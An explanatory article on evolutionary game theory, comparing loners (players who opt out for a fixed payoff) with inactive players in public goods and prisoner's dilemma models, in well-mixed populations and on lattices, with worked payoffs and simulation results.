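# Loners and inactive players in evolutionary games

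## The games, the dynamics and two ways of not playing

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviours spread through a population when individuals who do well in a game leave more offspring or attract more imitators. Much of it concerns cooperators, who give up some of their own payoff to benefit others, and defectors, who take the benefit without giving anything up. In most models both play every round, but some models add loners or inactive players, who sit out.

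A loner is a player whose strategy is to refuse the game and take a small fixed payoff instead. Others can inherit or copy that strategy, so the number of loners rises and falls with how well refusing does compared with playing.

An inactive player is a cooperator or a defector who misses a round. In most models it earns nothing and does not pass on its strategy while inactive, and it may play again in the next round.

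Loners and inactive players look the same within a single round, since neither takes its place in the game, and writers use "abstain" for both. They differ only after the round, when the model assigns payoffs and determines who copies whom. A modeller who wants to represent people who sometimes fail to turn up might use loners because they are the standard non-players. The model would then give the absentees a payoff for not playing and let others imitate their absence.

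### The public goods game

The usual game for groups is the public goods game. *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games* (Hauert, De Monte and colleagues, 2002) gives an example with six players. An experimenter gives each player one dollar and invites them to put it into a common pool. The experimenter triples the pool and divides it equally among all six, whether they paid in or not. If everybody invests, the pool grows from six dollars to eighteen and each player gets three, a gain of two.

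Now suppose one player keeps the dollar. The pool grows from five dollars to fifteen and pays each player $2.50, so the player who held back has $3.50. Investing would have left that player with $3.00, so defecting gained 50 cents. This gain doesn't depend on what the others do, because each dollar invested becomes three dollars shared among six people, which returns only 50 cents to the investor. If only one player contributes, that player ends up with 50 cents while the others have $1.50. Players who follow this reasoning all keep their money, and each forgoes the two-dollar gain. Real people often contribute more at first, but Hauert and colleagues note that contributions in repeated games drop to zero within a few rounds.

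In general, let N be the number of players and r the multiplication factor, the number by which the experimenter multiplies the pool. Each cooperator invests one unit. With n cooperators in the group, a defector earns rn/N and a cooperator earns rn/N − 1. A player who switches from defecting to cooperating adds r/N to everyone's share, including their own, but invests one unit, so their own payoff changes by r/N − 1. This is a loss whenever r is less than N. If r is also greater than 1, a group of cooperators earns more than a group of defectors, and the game is a social dilemma.

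When r exceeds N, a player gets back more than it invests. *Prisoner's Dilemma and Public Goods Games in Different Geometries* (Hauert and Szabó, 2003) points out that defectors still earn more than the cooperators in their own group, because everyone receives the same share but only cooperators contribute. Cooperation spreads anyway because payoffs are compared across groups, and a cooperator's group always has one more contribution than it would with a defector in its place.

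The loner's income, σ, must lie above 0, each player's payoff in a group of defectors, and below r − 1, each player's payoff in a group of cooperators. In the six-player example, the loner is sure to gain between zero and two dollars.

### The prisoner's dilemma and its weak version

With two players, the same conflict is the prisoner's dilemma. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Two cooperators each get the reward R, and two defectors each get the punishment P. When a cooperator meets a defector, the defector gets the temptation T and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S. (In public goods games with optional participation, S also stands for the number of players who take part, but the meaning is clear from context.) The payoffs must satisfy T > R > P > S, so defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, but two defectors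 each get less than two cooperators.

| Own move | Partner's move | Symbol | Public goods game for two, r = 1.5 | Weak prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | Cooperate | T | 0.75 | b |
| Cooperate | Cooperate | R | 0.50 | 1 |
| Defect | Defect | P | 0 | 0 |
| Cooperate | Defect | S | −0.25 | 0 |

Hauert and Szabó show that the correspondence also holds for larger groups. A public goods game among N players gives the same payoffs as a set of pairwise games, one for every pair in the group, in which a cooperator pays (N − r)/(N(N − 1)) to give its partner a benefit of r/N. For the six players and the tripled pool, that is a cost of 10 cents and a benefit of 50. Someone in a fully cooperative group then collects five benefits and pays five costs, for the same two dollars as before. Both the cost and the benefit depend on N, so each group size corresponds to a different pairwise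 game. If some of the people invited can refuse, the group size varies from one game to the next, and no single prisoner's dilemma is equivalent to the public goods game.

Simulations on lattices and networks mostly use a simplified game, the weak prisoner's dilemma, in which R = 1, P = S = 0 and T = b, so only the temptation b varies. The game is "weak" because a player facing a defector gets zero either way and loses nothing by cooperating. According to Szabó and Fáth's review *Evolutionary games on graphs*, Martin Nowak and Robert May found in 1992 that the weak game behaves on a lattice much like the strict one, provided S is only slightly negative in the strict game. The value of b usually ranges from 1 to 2, as in *Emergence of cooperation in a population with bimodal response behaviors* (2022). Above 2, two players who took turns exploiting each other would earn more than two who always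 cooperated.

Because P = 0 and an inactive player also earns zero, a defector surrounded by defectors loses nothing by missing a round, but one surrounded by cooperators loses a great deal. A loner earns σ, which is greater than P by definition, so refusing to play is better than mutual defection.

### How strategies spread

None of these models needs players who reason. A strategy's payoff stands for reproductive success, or for how attractive its user is as someone to imitate, and the population changes accordingly. The basic description is the replicator equation. If xᵢ is the share of the population using strategy i, πᵢ that strategy's average payoff and π̄ the average over everybody, then

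dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (πᵢ − π̄).

A strategy's share of the population grows when its payoff is above average and shrinks when it is below, in proportion to the gap. Because of the factor xᵢ, a strategy nobody uses stays at zero, however high its payoff would be.

In a compulsory public goods game with randomly formed groups, the average payoff to cooperators minus that to defectors is r/N − 1, whatever the mix, so the share x of cooperators obeys dx/dt = x(1 − x)(r/N − 1). With six players and a tripled pool, the last factor is −½, and a population that starts half cooperative is less than one per cent cooperative after ten units of time. The average gain per game falls from one dollar towards zero as players switch to the better-paid strategy.

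A simple imitation rule produces the replicator equation. Each player occasionally compares payoffs with another player chosen at random, and copies that player's strategy only if the other earned more, with a probability proportional to the difference. On a network the difference must be scaled, because players with many neighbours play more games and have larger total payoffs. *Dynamic instability of cooperation due to diverse activity patterns* (Xia, Meloni and colleagues, 2015) divides it by b times the larger of the two players' numbers of neighbours, which keeps the probability between 0 and 1.

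Physicists generally prefer a noisier rule, the Fermi function, whose name comes from a formula of the same shape in statistical physics. A player compares itself with one other player and copies that player's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp[(own payoff − other's payoff) / K]).

K measures the noise. When the payoffs are equal, the probability of copying is one half. Szabó and Hauert's *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games with optional participation*, the first study of the optional prisoner's dilemma on a lattice, sets K = 0.1, so a player copies someone who earned 0.2 more about 88 per cent of the time and someone who earned 0.2 less about 12 per cent of the time. As K approaches zero, the mistakes disappear. Some papers write the same rule with a "selection strength", equal to 1/K, that multiplies the payoff difference.

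Proportional imitation and the Fermi rule treat players who earn nothing differently. If payoffs are never negative, nobody copies a player who earned zero under proportional imitation, because nobody earned less, so inactive players' strategies don't spread. Under the Fermi rule, a player who earned zero can still be copied, with probability one half if the other player also earned zero. A modeller who uses the Fermi rule and wants to keep inactive players from spreading their strategies has to add that restriction separately.

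### Well-mixed and structured populations

In a well-mixed population, each game is played by a random draw of players, and players may copy anyone in the population. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) applies the Fermi rule in this way, drawing two players at random for each comparison. Cooperators and defectors meet the same mixture of partners, so in a prisoner's dilemma defectors earn more on average at every possible mixture. Szabó and Fáth show that cooperators then vanish, whatever the level of noise and however many games each player plays.

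That result depends on imitation. If players instead compare both strategies, including one that nobody around them uses, and sometimes make mistakes, some cooperators always remain. According to Szabó and Fáth, the share of cooperators rises from zero to one half as the noise increases. These players cooperate by mistake, since defecting still gives the higher payoff.

In a structured population players meet only their neighbours. The simplest structure is a square lattice with one player on each site and opposite edges joined, so that there is no border. *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation* (2025) uses such a lattice with 40,000 players. Each player plays with its four neighbours and adds up the payoffs. The program then picks a player at random and one of its neighbours, and applies the Fermi rule to the pair. With probability 0.00001, the chosen player switches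 to a random strategy instead, so a strategy that has died out by chance can come back.

Cooperators can survive on a lattice because they end up next to each other. Szabó and Fáth show this by counting payoffs along a border between cooperators and defectors in the weak prisoner's dilemma with eight neighbours per player. They use Nowak and May's updating rule, in which all players update at once, each adopting the strategy of the highest earner among itself and its neighbours.

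When a solid block of cooperators faces a solid block of defectors along a straight line, each cooperator on the line has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5. Each defector on the line touches three cooperators and earns 3b. At b = 1.5 that is 4.5, so the defectors on the line turn into cooperators and the border advances. The cooperators on the line don't turn into defectors, because the cooperators one row behind them have eight cooperating neighbours and earn 8. The border advances when b is below 5/3, stands still when b is between 5/3 and 8/3, and retreats when b is above 8/3.

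But where a corner of the defectors' block juts into the cooperators, the defector at the tip has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5b, or 7.5. Its highest-scoring cooperating neighbour earns 7, so it keeps defecting, as do the defectors on either side of it. Szabó and Hauert describe the same contest on a lattice where each player has four neighbours. There, clusters of cooperators grow along straight edges and lose ground at corners and along ragged edges.

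Noise makes the edges of cooperator clusters irregular. When players with four neighbours update one at a time under the Fermi rule with K = 0.4, cooperators die out once b passes about 1.073, according to Szabó and Fáth. In a well-mixed population they die out for any b above 1, so the lattice helps only a little here. It helps more in larger groups. Cooperators in a well-mixed public goods game need r to exceed N, but in Hauert and Szabó's simulations on a square lattice they persist from an r of about 2.4 in groups of five and about 3.3 in groups of nine.

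In other networks, unlike in a lattice, the number of neighbours varies between players. Most players in a random network have roughly similar numbers, while scale-free networks contain a few hubs, players with far more neighbours than most. A cooperating hub can sustain cooperation among many less connected players, so a hub's absence matters more than another player's.

### A strategy and a state

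A strategy is what a player's offspring inherit or other players imitate, and the replicator equation describes how its share of the population changes. For a loner, refusing to play is a strategy that competes on the same terms as cooperating and defecting. It can take over the population, go extinct, or join the other two in cyclic dominance, where each strategy beats one of the others and loses to the other, as in rock-paper-scissors.

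Inactivity is a state that a player passes through without changing strategy. Xia and colleagues, who explicitly distinguish it from being a loner, give each player an activation probability a, the chance of taking part in a given round. If a is 0.8 for everyone in a population of 10,000, about 2,000 players sit out each round, whether or not this benefits them. Payoffs don't affect that number, and nobody learns inactivity from a neighbour. Loners, in contrast, might number 2,000 in one round and none a few hundred rounds later.

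A model that tracks strategy and state separately has four kinds of player instead of the two in a compulsory game: active and inactive cooperators, and active and inactive defectors. *Temporal Interaction and its Role in the Evolution of Cooperation* (2024) uses all four. Only active players reconsider their strategies in that model, so an inactive cooperator is still a cooperator when it returns. In the model of Xia and colleagues, an inactive player has a payoff of zero and may adopt the strategy of any active neighbour with a positive payoff, so a cooperator can sit out one round and return as a defector.

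## What loners do in a well-mixed population

A compulsory public goods game in a well-mixed population ends with everybody defecting. Hauert and colleagues found in 2002 that cooperators survive if players can refuse to take part, even when they have no memory, meet at random and can't tell who defected.

Hauert, De Monte and colleagues give a fuller mathematical account in *Oscillations in Optional Public Good Games* (2001), published in the *Journal of Theoretical Biology* in 2002 as *Replicator dynamics for optional public good games*. They compare the loner to a hunter in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* who goes off alone to catch a hare instead of joining a stag hunt, which depends on everyone's effort. The hare is worth less than a share of the stag, but catching it doesn't depend on anyone else.

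### The game with an exit

Let x, y and z be the shares of cooperators, defectors and loners in a large population. From time to time, N randomly drawn players are invited to a public goods game. They chose their strategies before the draw, so nobody can react to who else is in the group. The loners decline and receive σ each. The remaining S players divide the pool, so the payoffs of the compulsory game hold with S in place of N. If the group has n cooperators, a defector earns rn/S and a cooperator rn/S − 1.

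If only one player accepts, no game takes place and that player receives the loner's payoff σ. Without this rule, a lone cooperator would get its own investment back multiplied by r, for a guaranteed profit of r − 1.

With σ between 0 and r − 1 and r between 1 and N, as before, the game is a social dilemma if all N players accept. But each unit invested now returns r/S to the investor, and S may be well below N. With r = 3, a dollar invested returns 60 cents in a group of five, a dollar in a group of three, and $1.50 in a pair. Loners change the game only by making groups smaller, and in a small enough group an investor gets back at least the amount invested.

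### The payoffs

A player who accepts the invitation doesn't know how many others will. Each of the other N − 1 players accepts with probability 1 − z, so the group has S members with probability

C(N−1, S−1) (1 − z)^(S−1) z^(N−S),

where C(N−1, S−1) counts the ways of choosing the S − 1 co-players. Write f = x/(x + y) for the share of cooperators among those willing to play. A defector in a group of S meets (S − 1)f cooperators on average and so earns rf(S − 1)/S. Averaging over all group sizes, and adding σ for the cases in which nobody else turns up, gives the defector's expected payoff:

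P_d = σz^(N−1) + rf [1 − (1 − z^N)/(N(1 − z))].

The cooperator's payoff follows from a comparison. In a group of S, a player who switches from cooperating to defecting saves the investment of 1 and loses the r/S it would have returned, a net change of 1 − r/S. The average of this quantity over all groups of two or more is the defector's advantage, F(z) = P_d − P_c:

F(z) = 1 + (r − 1)z^(N−1) − (r/N)(1 − z^N)/(1 − z).

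When there are no loners, F is 1 − r/N, the defector's advantage in the compulsory game. F does not depend on σ or f, so whether cooperators or defectors earn more depends only on how many people stay out, not on how many participants cooperate.

For N = 5 and r = 3, defectors earn 0.4 more than cooperators when everyone takes part. This advantage, F, falls to zero when about 46 per cent of the population are loners, and at 80 per cent cooperators earn about 0.2 more than defectors.

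### How the worse-paid player in every group can be better paid on average

F can be negative even though, in every group, each defector earns exactly one unit more than each cooperator. Hauert and colleagues explain this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a difference that holds within every group reverses when the groups are pooled.

One example has two groups of ten, with r = 5 and a contribution of $1 per cooperator. In the first group, eight cooperators and two defectors share a pool of $40, so cooperators net $3 each and defectors $4. In the second, two cooperators and eight defectors share a pool of $10, so cooperators net nothing and defectors $1 each. Defectors earn $1 more than cooperators in both groups. But eight of the ten cooperators are in the first group and eight of the ten defectors are in the second, so cooperators average $2.40 and defectors $1.60.

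The example sorts the players unevenly by hand, but random grouping also does some of this sorting, because a cooperator's group always contains at least one cooperator. Suppose that r = 3, half the participants cooperate, and they meet in random pairs. Two cooperators earn 2 each and two defectors earn nothing. In a mixed pair the cooperator earns 0.5 and the defector 1.5. Each player is equally likely to meet either type, so cooperators average 1.25 and defectors 0.75. A player's own contribution is half of the possible total in a pair but only a fifth in a group of five, where the effect is too weak to make up for the cost of investing.

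### The cycle

The payoff formulas give the following values for N = 5, r = 3 and σ = 1 in three populations, each dominated by one strategy.

| Cooperators, defectors, loners | Cooperator earns | Defector earns | Loner earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 1.74 | 2.07 | 1 |
| 10%, 80%, 10% | −0.07 | 0.26 | 1 |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 1.10 | 0.90 | 1 |

Defectors earn the most when most players cooperate, loners when most defect, and cooperators when most stay out, a cycle known as cyclic dominance. Cooperators do best among loners only when groups are small, and their advantage is small and temporary. As they earn more than loners, more players join, groups grow, and defectors again do best. Participants in laboratory games have since gone through the same sequence.

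The replicator equation turns these payoffs into a path through time. Hauert and colleagues rewrite it in terms of f, the cooperators' share of the participants, and z, the loners' share of the population:

df/dt = −f(1 − f)F(z)

dz/dt = [σ − (r − 1)f] z(1 − z)(1 − z^(N−1)).

Cooperators gain on defectors whenever F(z) is negative, which happens when there are enough loners. The number of loners grows whenever f is below σ/(r − 1). Each cooperator adds a net r − 1 to its group, so participants gain (r − 1)f each on average, and staying out is better when this is less than σ.

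The outcome depends on whether F ever becomes negative. F is an average of terms 1 − r/S with S at least 2. If r is 2 or less, none of these terms is negative, so defectors always gain on cooperators and f falls towards zero. The population ends up with only loners, but that state isn't stable in the usual sense. If a few cooperators appear by chance, they earn r − 1 from one another, which is more than σ, and their number grows. Defectors then exploit them, participation collapses, and the population returns to all loners. A path that leaves a point and returns to it is called a homoclinic orbit. In this regime cooperation comes in short bursts, each of which needs a new disturbance to set it off.

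If r is greater than 2, investing in a pair is profitable. When nearly everyone is a loner, almost every group that forms is a pair, so F is negative. When everyone takes part, F is positive because r is below N. Hauert and colleagues prove that F crosses zero exactly once in between, at a share of loners they call ẑ. All three strategies therefore earn the same in only one mixture, where the share of loners is ẑ and cooperators make up σ/(r − 1) of the participants. For N = 5, r = 3 and σ = 1, the mixture is 46 per cent loners and 27 per cent each of cooperators and defectors.

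A population that starts anywhere else with all three strategies present cycles around this mixture forever. If few participants cooperate, loners increase until groups are small. Small groups favour cooperators, and as their share grows, taking part becomes attractive and loners decline. Groups then grow again, and defectors become common.

One can prove that the path closes on itself rather than spiralling in or out. Dividing both equations by the same positive quantity changes the speed of movement but not the path, and it makes the rate of change of f depend only on z and that of z only on f. Such a system has a quantity that stays constant along each path, as energy does in a pendulum without friction. Here that quantity has a single peak at the mixed equilibrium and falls without limit towards the edges, where one of the strategies is missing. The paths follow its contour lines, which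 are therefore closed loops.

### How N, r and σ move the equilibrium

Hauert, Haiden and Sigmund (2004), in *The Dynamics of Public Goods*, worked out how the equilibrium responds to each parameter. The formulas give these values:

| N | r | σ | Loners | Cooperators | Defectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 46% | 27% | 27% |
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 76% | 12% | 12% |
| 5 | 3 | 1.5 | 46% | 40% | 13% |
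| 5 | 2.5 | 1 | 66% | 23% | 11% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 1 | 10% | 26% | 64% |

Inviting more people to each game increases the number of loners, because more of those invited have to refuse before groups are small enough for cooperation to be worthwhile. The ratio of cooperators to defectors stays the same. A higher payoff for loners doesn't change the number of loners, but it raises the share of cooperators among the participants, because people only take part if they do at least as well as they would by staying out.

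The least expected result is that a more productive public good (a larger r) draws in more participants, but a smaller proportion of them cooperate. Participants gain (r − 1)f on average, and people join until this equals σ, so a larger r allows a larger proportion of defectors among them. As a share of the whole population, cooperators first increase with r and then decline slightly.

When r reaches N, the dilemma disappears even in a full group, and cooperation becomes stable. At exactly r = N, cooperators and defectors earn the same as long as everyone takes part, so their shares drift at random. Hauert (2003) points out in his tutorial *Volunteering in Public Goods games* that occasional loners then give cooperators an advantage, because any group that a loner sits out has fewer than r members. The population ends up close to full cooperation.

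### Why nobody gains in the long run

At the mixed equilibrium all three strategies earn the same payoff, which must be σ because loners always earn σ. The same holds on average over each cycle, although cooperators sometimes earn much more than loners.

Under the replicator equation, the logarithm of a strategy's share changes at a rate equal to the strategy's payoff minus the population's average payoff. Each share returns to its starting value after one full cycle, so these differences average to zero, and each strategy's average payoff over the cycle equals the population's. Loners always earn σ, so cooperators, defectors and the population as a whole also average σ over a cycle.

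This is the "Red Queen" of the 2002 paper's title, named after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. In the example with r = 3 and σ = 1, players earn 0 in the compulsory game and 1 in the voluntary game, while full cooperation would give them 2. Voluntary participation rescues the population from mutual defection, but everyone could have had the same income by never playing. The public good creates wealth at some points in the cycle, but the defectors' gains and the cooperators' losses that follow use it up.

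The size of the cycle affects how much cooperation there is. Over any cycle, cooperators make up σ/(r − 1) of the participants on average, but the average number of participants depends on which cycle the population starts on. In numerical calculations by Hauert and colleagues, the larger the cycle, the closer the average population is to all loners. They suggest that this is because change is very slow near the all-loner state, where few games take place, so payoffs hardly differ and players have little reason to switch. A population on a large cycle therefore spends most of its time near that state before cooperation starts again.

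### Why the mechanism fails in pairs

If N = 2, the formula for the defector's advantage reduces to

F(z) = (1 − r/2)(1 − z).

A two-player game is a dilemma only if r is less than 2, and then F is positive for every z below 1. Loners can't usefully shrink the group, because if one player refuses, neither plays. The defector's advantage in the remaining games stays the same.

The same is true of the weak prisoner's dilemma with loners that Szabó and Hauert studied, in which a loner and its partner both receive σ. Cooperators and defectors do equally well against loners and equally well against defectors, but against a cooperator, a defector gets b and another cooperator gets only 1. Defectors therefore gain on cooperators whenever any cooperators are present, loners then replace the defectors, and the well-mixed population ends up all loners from any starting mixture. On a lattice, however,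 cooperators survive.

So in a large population, the cycle occurs only if at least three players are sampled and the public good more than doubles contributions. Both conditions arise because the smallest possible group is a pair.

### Other ways of choosing a strategy

Hauert and colleagues describe the system as highly degenerate, meaning that small changes to the model usually destroy properties such as its closed loops. Nothing pulls the population towards the equilibrium or pushes it away, so a slightly different rule for updating strategies can do either.

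Under the "imitate the better" rule, players always copy someone who earned more, however small the difference, instead of using proportional imitation. Hauert and colleagues show that the equilibrium may then attract the population, repel it, or have closed loops around it, depending on the parameters. For N = 5, r = 3 and σ = 1, the closed loops remain. Simulations in the 2002 paper, with 5,000 individuals and the same parameters, showed steady oscillations. These continued despite random changes of strategy, occasional copying of players who earned less, and random variation in σ, r and N.

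Under the best-reply rule, players know the composition of the population and switch to whichever strategy currently has the highest payoff, even if nobody near them is using it. The oscillations die down, and the population settles at the mixed equilibrium. If the population starts with a great many defectors, however, everyone first becomes a loner, and the population moves towards the equilibrium only after a few cooperators have appeared by chance.

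Under all three rules, cooperators, defectors and loners replace one another in the same order. The rule determines whether these cycles continue, shrink or grow, so the model is equally consistent with real populations that settle down and ones that oscillate.

### Finite populations

In a finite population, chance alone breaks the closed loops, because random copying moves the population from one loop to another. Hauert notes that under replicator-type imitation the paths spiral outwards until only one strategy is left. Under the imitate-the-better rule, a weakly attracting cycle often forms instead and keeps all three strategies in the population.

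Stock, Valverde and colleagues (2024), in *Interplay of Reward and Size of Groups in the Optional Public Goods*, simulated populations of up to 10,000 players who update by the Fermi rule and cannot reintroduce a lost strategy. They set σ = 1 and started with equal numbers of each type. With samples of five and little noise (K = 0.1), the three strategies coexisted with small fluctuations at r = 2.5 and oscillated widely at r = 3.5. With more noise (K = 1), most populations cycled for a while and then lost two strategies. In samples of eight with r near 3, the survivors were about equally likely to be cooperators, defectors or loners. Larger populations cycled for longer, and the peak average time until only one strategy remained was about ten times as long with 4,096 players as with 1,024.

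They also report that loners always win when r is 2 or less, and that in samples of two the outcome switches directly from all loners to all cooperators, without cycles. These results agree with the theory but hardly test it. With σ = 1, a loner earns at least as much as a member of a fully cooperative group when r is 2 or less, so loners should win whatever the group size. In pairs, cycles are impossible because r would have to be above σ + 1 and below N, which both equal 2.

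If strategies can reappear, a finite population has no final state, but we can still ask how much time it spends in each state. Traulsen and Hauert (2009) calculate this in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* for the case where new strategies are very rare. Each new strategy then either takes over or disappears before the next one arrives, so the population nearly always consists of a single type. They also assume that imitation is so strong that players always copy anyone who earned more.

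Under these assumptions, one defector is certain to take over a population of cooperators, and one loner is certain to take over a population of defectors. A single cooperator takes over a population of loners half the time. It has nobody to play with, so it earns σ like the loners and is as likely to disappear as to be copied. Once there are two cooperators, they can play each other and are certain to take over.

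Half of the newcomers in any population are of the type that can't invade it, so a population of cooperators or defectors changes with probability 1/2 each time a newcomer arrives. For a population of loners the probability is 1/4, because the type that can invade it succeeds only half the time. Loners therefore last twice as long as cooperators or defectors, and the population spends half its time as loners and a quarter each as cooperators and defectors. Without loners it would spend almost all its time as defectors.

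These shares don't depend on r, σ or N, as long as r is below N and σ is between 0 and r − 1. They hold even for r below 2 and for pairs, where the replicator equation leads to a population of loners. Because newcomers are rare, cooperators who arrive among loners meet no defectors until they have taken over. With the three strategies kept apart in this way, the cycle no longer depends on small groups in which cooperators do better than defectors.

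The one-quarter share for cooperators depends on how players imitate. In *Via Freedom to Coercion*, a paper mainly about punishment, Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007) used a gentler rule, under which a player's chance of being copied rises in proportion to its payoff. For 100 players with N = 5, r = 3, σ = 1 and no punishment, they calculated that the population spends 39 per cent of the time as cooperators, 13 per cent as defectors and 48 per cent as loners. Defection is short-lived because one loner takes over a population of defectors in about a quarter of attempts, while one defector takes over a population of cooperators in only about 8 per cent. Under both rules, the population consists of loners about half the time.

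### Imitation within groups

All these models let players copy anyone in the population. *Group-Level Imitation May Stabilize Cooperation* (Bousseyroux, Zérah and Benzaquen, 2025) keeps the 2002 game and changes only whom players can copy. It divides the population into two groups. Players for each public goods game are still drawn from the whole population, but they compare payoffs and copy strategies only within their own group.

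Members of both groups play in the same games, so each strategy earns the same average payoff in either group. The ratio of cooperators to defectors therefore changes by the same factor in both. If it starts twice as high in one group as in the other, it stays twice as high, and the same goes for the ratio of cooperators to loners. These permanent differences between the groups determine what happens to the cycle.

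With samples of seven, r = 4, σ = 1 and 70 per cent of the population in one group, the numerical solutions had three outcomes, depending on the starting mixture. From some mixtures, both groups spiralled in to a steady state. From others, the swings grew until the population moved along the edges of the cycle, with nearly everyone using one strategy at a time. Closed loops appeared only on the boundary between these two outcomes, which includes mixtures where the groups start out identical and the model reduces to the original one.

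The population reached a steady state when one group started with a larger share of cooperators and the other with a larger share of loners, and the ratio between the two groups' shares of defectors lay between the ratios for cooperators and loners. In one example, the first group started with 20 per cent cooperators and 66 per cent loners, and the second with 55 per cent cooperators and 35 per cent loners. These conditions usually fail if nearly everyone in one group starts with the same strategy, and the population can't settle later because the initial differences never disappear.

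Imitation within groups can stop the oscillations, but it doesn't produce more cooperation. The whole population's steady state has the same shares as the equilibrium of the 2002 model, which for these parameters are about 44 per cent loners, 19 per cent cooperators and 37 per cent defectors. The average payoff is still σ.

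## Loners on lattices and networks

In a well-mixed population, loners sustain cooperation only in groups of three or more, and the shares of cooperators, defectors and loners rise and fall in cycles. On a lattice, cooperators survive alongside loners even in pairwise games. The overall shares settle because different parts of the lattice are at different stages of the cycle.

### The public goods game on a square lattice

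Szabó and Hauert, in *Phase transitions and volunteering in spatial public goods games*, place one player on each site of a square lattice with at least 400 sites along each side. A group consists of a player and its four nearest neighbours, so N = 5. Payoffs follow the same rules as in a well-mixed population. In one step, the simulation does the following:

1. It picks a player at random and calculates that player's payoff from one game with its four neighbours.
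2. It picks one of those neighbours at random and calculates the neighbour's payoff from a game with the neighbour's own four neighbours.
3. The first player copies the second according to the Fermi rule, with a cost of switching, τ, added to its own payoff.

With σ = 1, K = τ = 0.1 and r = 3, a defector with one cooperating and three defecting neighbours earns 0.6. If it compares itself with a loner, it becomes a loner 95 per cent of the time, while a loner that compares itself with that defector becomes a defector less than 1 per cent of the time.

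Each player belongs to five overlapping groups, one centred on itself and one on each neighbour. To speed up the simulation, Szabó and Hauert count only the game in the group centred on the player, and they report that this makes little difference.

At r = 3, the payoffs allow each strategy to invade another. A cooperator with at least one cooperating neighbour and no defecting ones earns r − 1 = 2, however many of its neighbours are loners. Its loner neighbours earn 1, so clusters of cooperators spread into areas of loners. Defectors whose neighbours are all defectors or loners earn nothing, so loners spread into areas of defectors.

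Whether cooperators or defectors spread depends on the shape of the border between them. A lone defector among cooperators earns 2.4 while the cooperators next to it earn 1.4, so defection spreads. Along a straight border, each cooperator earns 1.4 and each defector only 0.6, which favours the cooperators. But when a defector on this border switches to cooperating, it has three defecting neighbours and earns 0.2, while the defectors on either side of it now earn 1.2. It is likely to switch back, and the border becomes ragged. Without loners, defectors win overall at this value of r.

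These three invasions produce travelling waves. A patch of cooperators spreads into the loners on one side while defectors invade it from the other, and loners replace the defectors behind them. Each site cycles through all three strategies, but according to the review *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* (2014), their shares across the whole lattice stay constant.

### Which strategies survive as r rises

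When r is below σ + 1, even a group of cooperators earns less than loners do, so only loners survive. Above that value all three strategies coexist, unless r is so large that loners die out. Hauert simulated a version in which players have eight neighbours and play in randomly chosen groups of five. Hauert and colleagues simulated one in which each player and its eight neighbours form a group of nine. All three models in the table use σ = 1.

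| Model | Only loners | All three strategies | No loners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 neighbours, groups of 5 (Szabó and Hauert) | r below 2 | 2 to 4.60 | above 4.60 |
| 8 neighbours, groups of 5 (Hauert) | r below 2 | 2 to 3.01 | above 3.01 |
| 8 neighbours, groups of 9 (Hauert and colleagues) | r below 2 | 2 to 4.17 | above 4.17 |

Once loners are gone, cooperators and defectors coexist as they would in a compulsory game. In Hauert's model, defectors also die out when r exceeds 3.68, leaving only cooperators. The last defectors can take 20,000 to 30,000 generations to disappear.

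Just above r = 2, defectors are rare. They form small islands in areas of cooperators, loners replace the defectors, and cooperators then replace the loners. Cooperators and loners are about equally common, and their areas grow larger as r approaches 2. Szabó and Hauert found that defectors easily die out by chance in this range unless the lattice is very large. Once defectors are gone, cooperators take over completely, because they earn slightly more than loners and nobody exploits them. So a small simulation can end in full cooperation at a value of r where a large one keeps all three strategies.

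### With and without loners

Loners greatly extend the range of r in which cooperators survive. With four neighbours per player and groups of five, cooperators need an r of about 4.53 in the compulsory game, but only 2 if players can refuse to take part. Loners persist up to an r of 4.60, so between about 4.53 and 4.60 they are present even though cooperators could survive without them.

Hauert and colleagues made the same comparison for groups of nine. Every site is the centre of one game, so each player takes part in up to nine games and adds up the payoffs. In each generation, 80 per cent of players compare payoffs with a neighbour and, if the neighbour earned more, copy it with a probability proportional to the difference. Cooperators survive without loners only if r is at least about 3.90, but with loners they survive whenever r is above σ + 1, which is 2 here.

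The threshold for the compulsory game depends on the copying rule. If everyone instead copies the most successful player in the neighbourhood, the threshold is close to 3, as the payoffs along a straight border between cooperators and defectors show. A cooperator on the border plays three games with nine cooperators, counting itself, three with six and three with three. It earns 3 × (r/9) × (9 + 6 + 3) − 9 = 6r − 9. A defector on the border plays three games with six cooperators, three with three and three with none, and earns 3r. The cooperators advance if 6r − 9 > 3r, which means r > 3.

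With random copying, borders become ragged and cooperators need a larger r. At r = 3.8 they die out in the compulsory game. With loners, defectors typically surround a cluster of cooperators, and loners surround the defectors. Sometimes the cooperators break through the defectors and spread into the area occupied by loners.

### Why the average payoff can fall below σ

In the lattice model of Hauert and colleagues, cooperators earn more on average than defectors because they mostly play with one another. Yet when r is low, the population's average payoff is less than the loner's payoff σ, so the population would do better on average without the public goods game.

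As in a well-mixed population, participants do better than loners only if the share of cooperators among them is greater than σ/(r − 1). With r = 2.2 and σ = 1, more than five in six participants must cooperate, because even a full group of cooperators earns only 0.2 more per player than loners do.

In a well-mixed population, the long-run average payoff is still σ, because players leave the game when participants do worse than loners. On a lattice, players compare themselves only with neighbours. A defector in the middle of a block of defectors earns nothing, but it can't become a loner until loners reach it. Strategies therefore spread according to payoffs at the borders, and the average payoff can be lower than σ, as here, or higher, as in the prisoner's dilemma below.

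### The prisoner's dilemma with loners

Szabó and Hauert used the same approach for the weak prisoner's dilemma. Players have four neighbours, play a separate game with each and add up the payoffs. If either player is a loner, both receive σ:

| Own strategy | Against a defector | Against a cooperator | Against a loner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defector | 0 | b | σ |
| Cooperator | 0 | 1 | σ |
| Loner | σ | σ | σ |

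In a well-mixed population, everyone in this game ends up a loner. On the lattice with σ = 0.3 and K = 0.1, loners die out when b is below about 1.026, because there are too few defectors for them to replace. For larger b, all three strategies coexist. Szabó and Fáth report that with loners, cooperators survive however large b is, but without them, cooperators die out once b exceeds about 1.1, even at the most favourable noise level.

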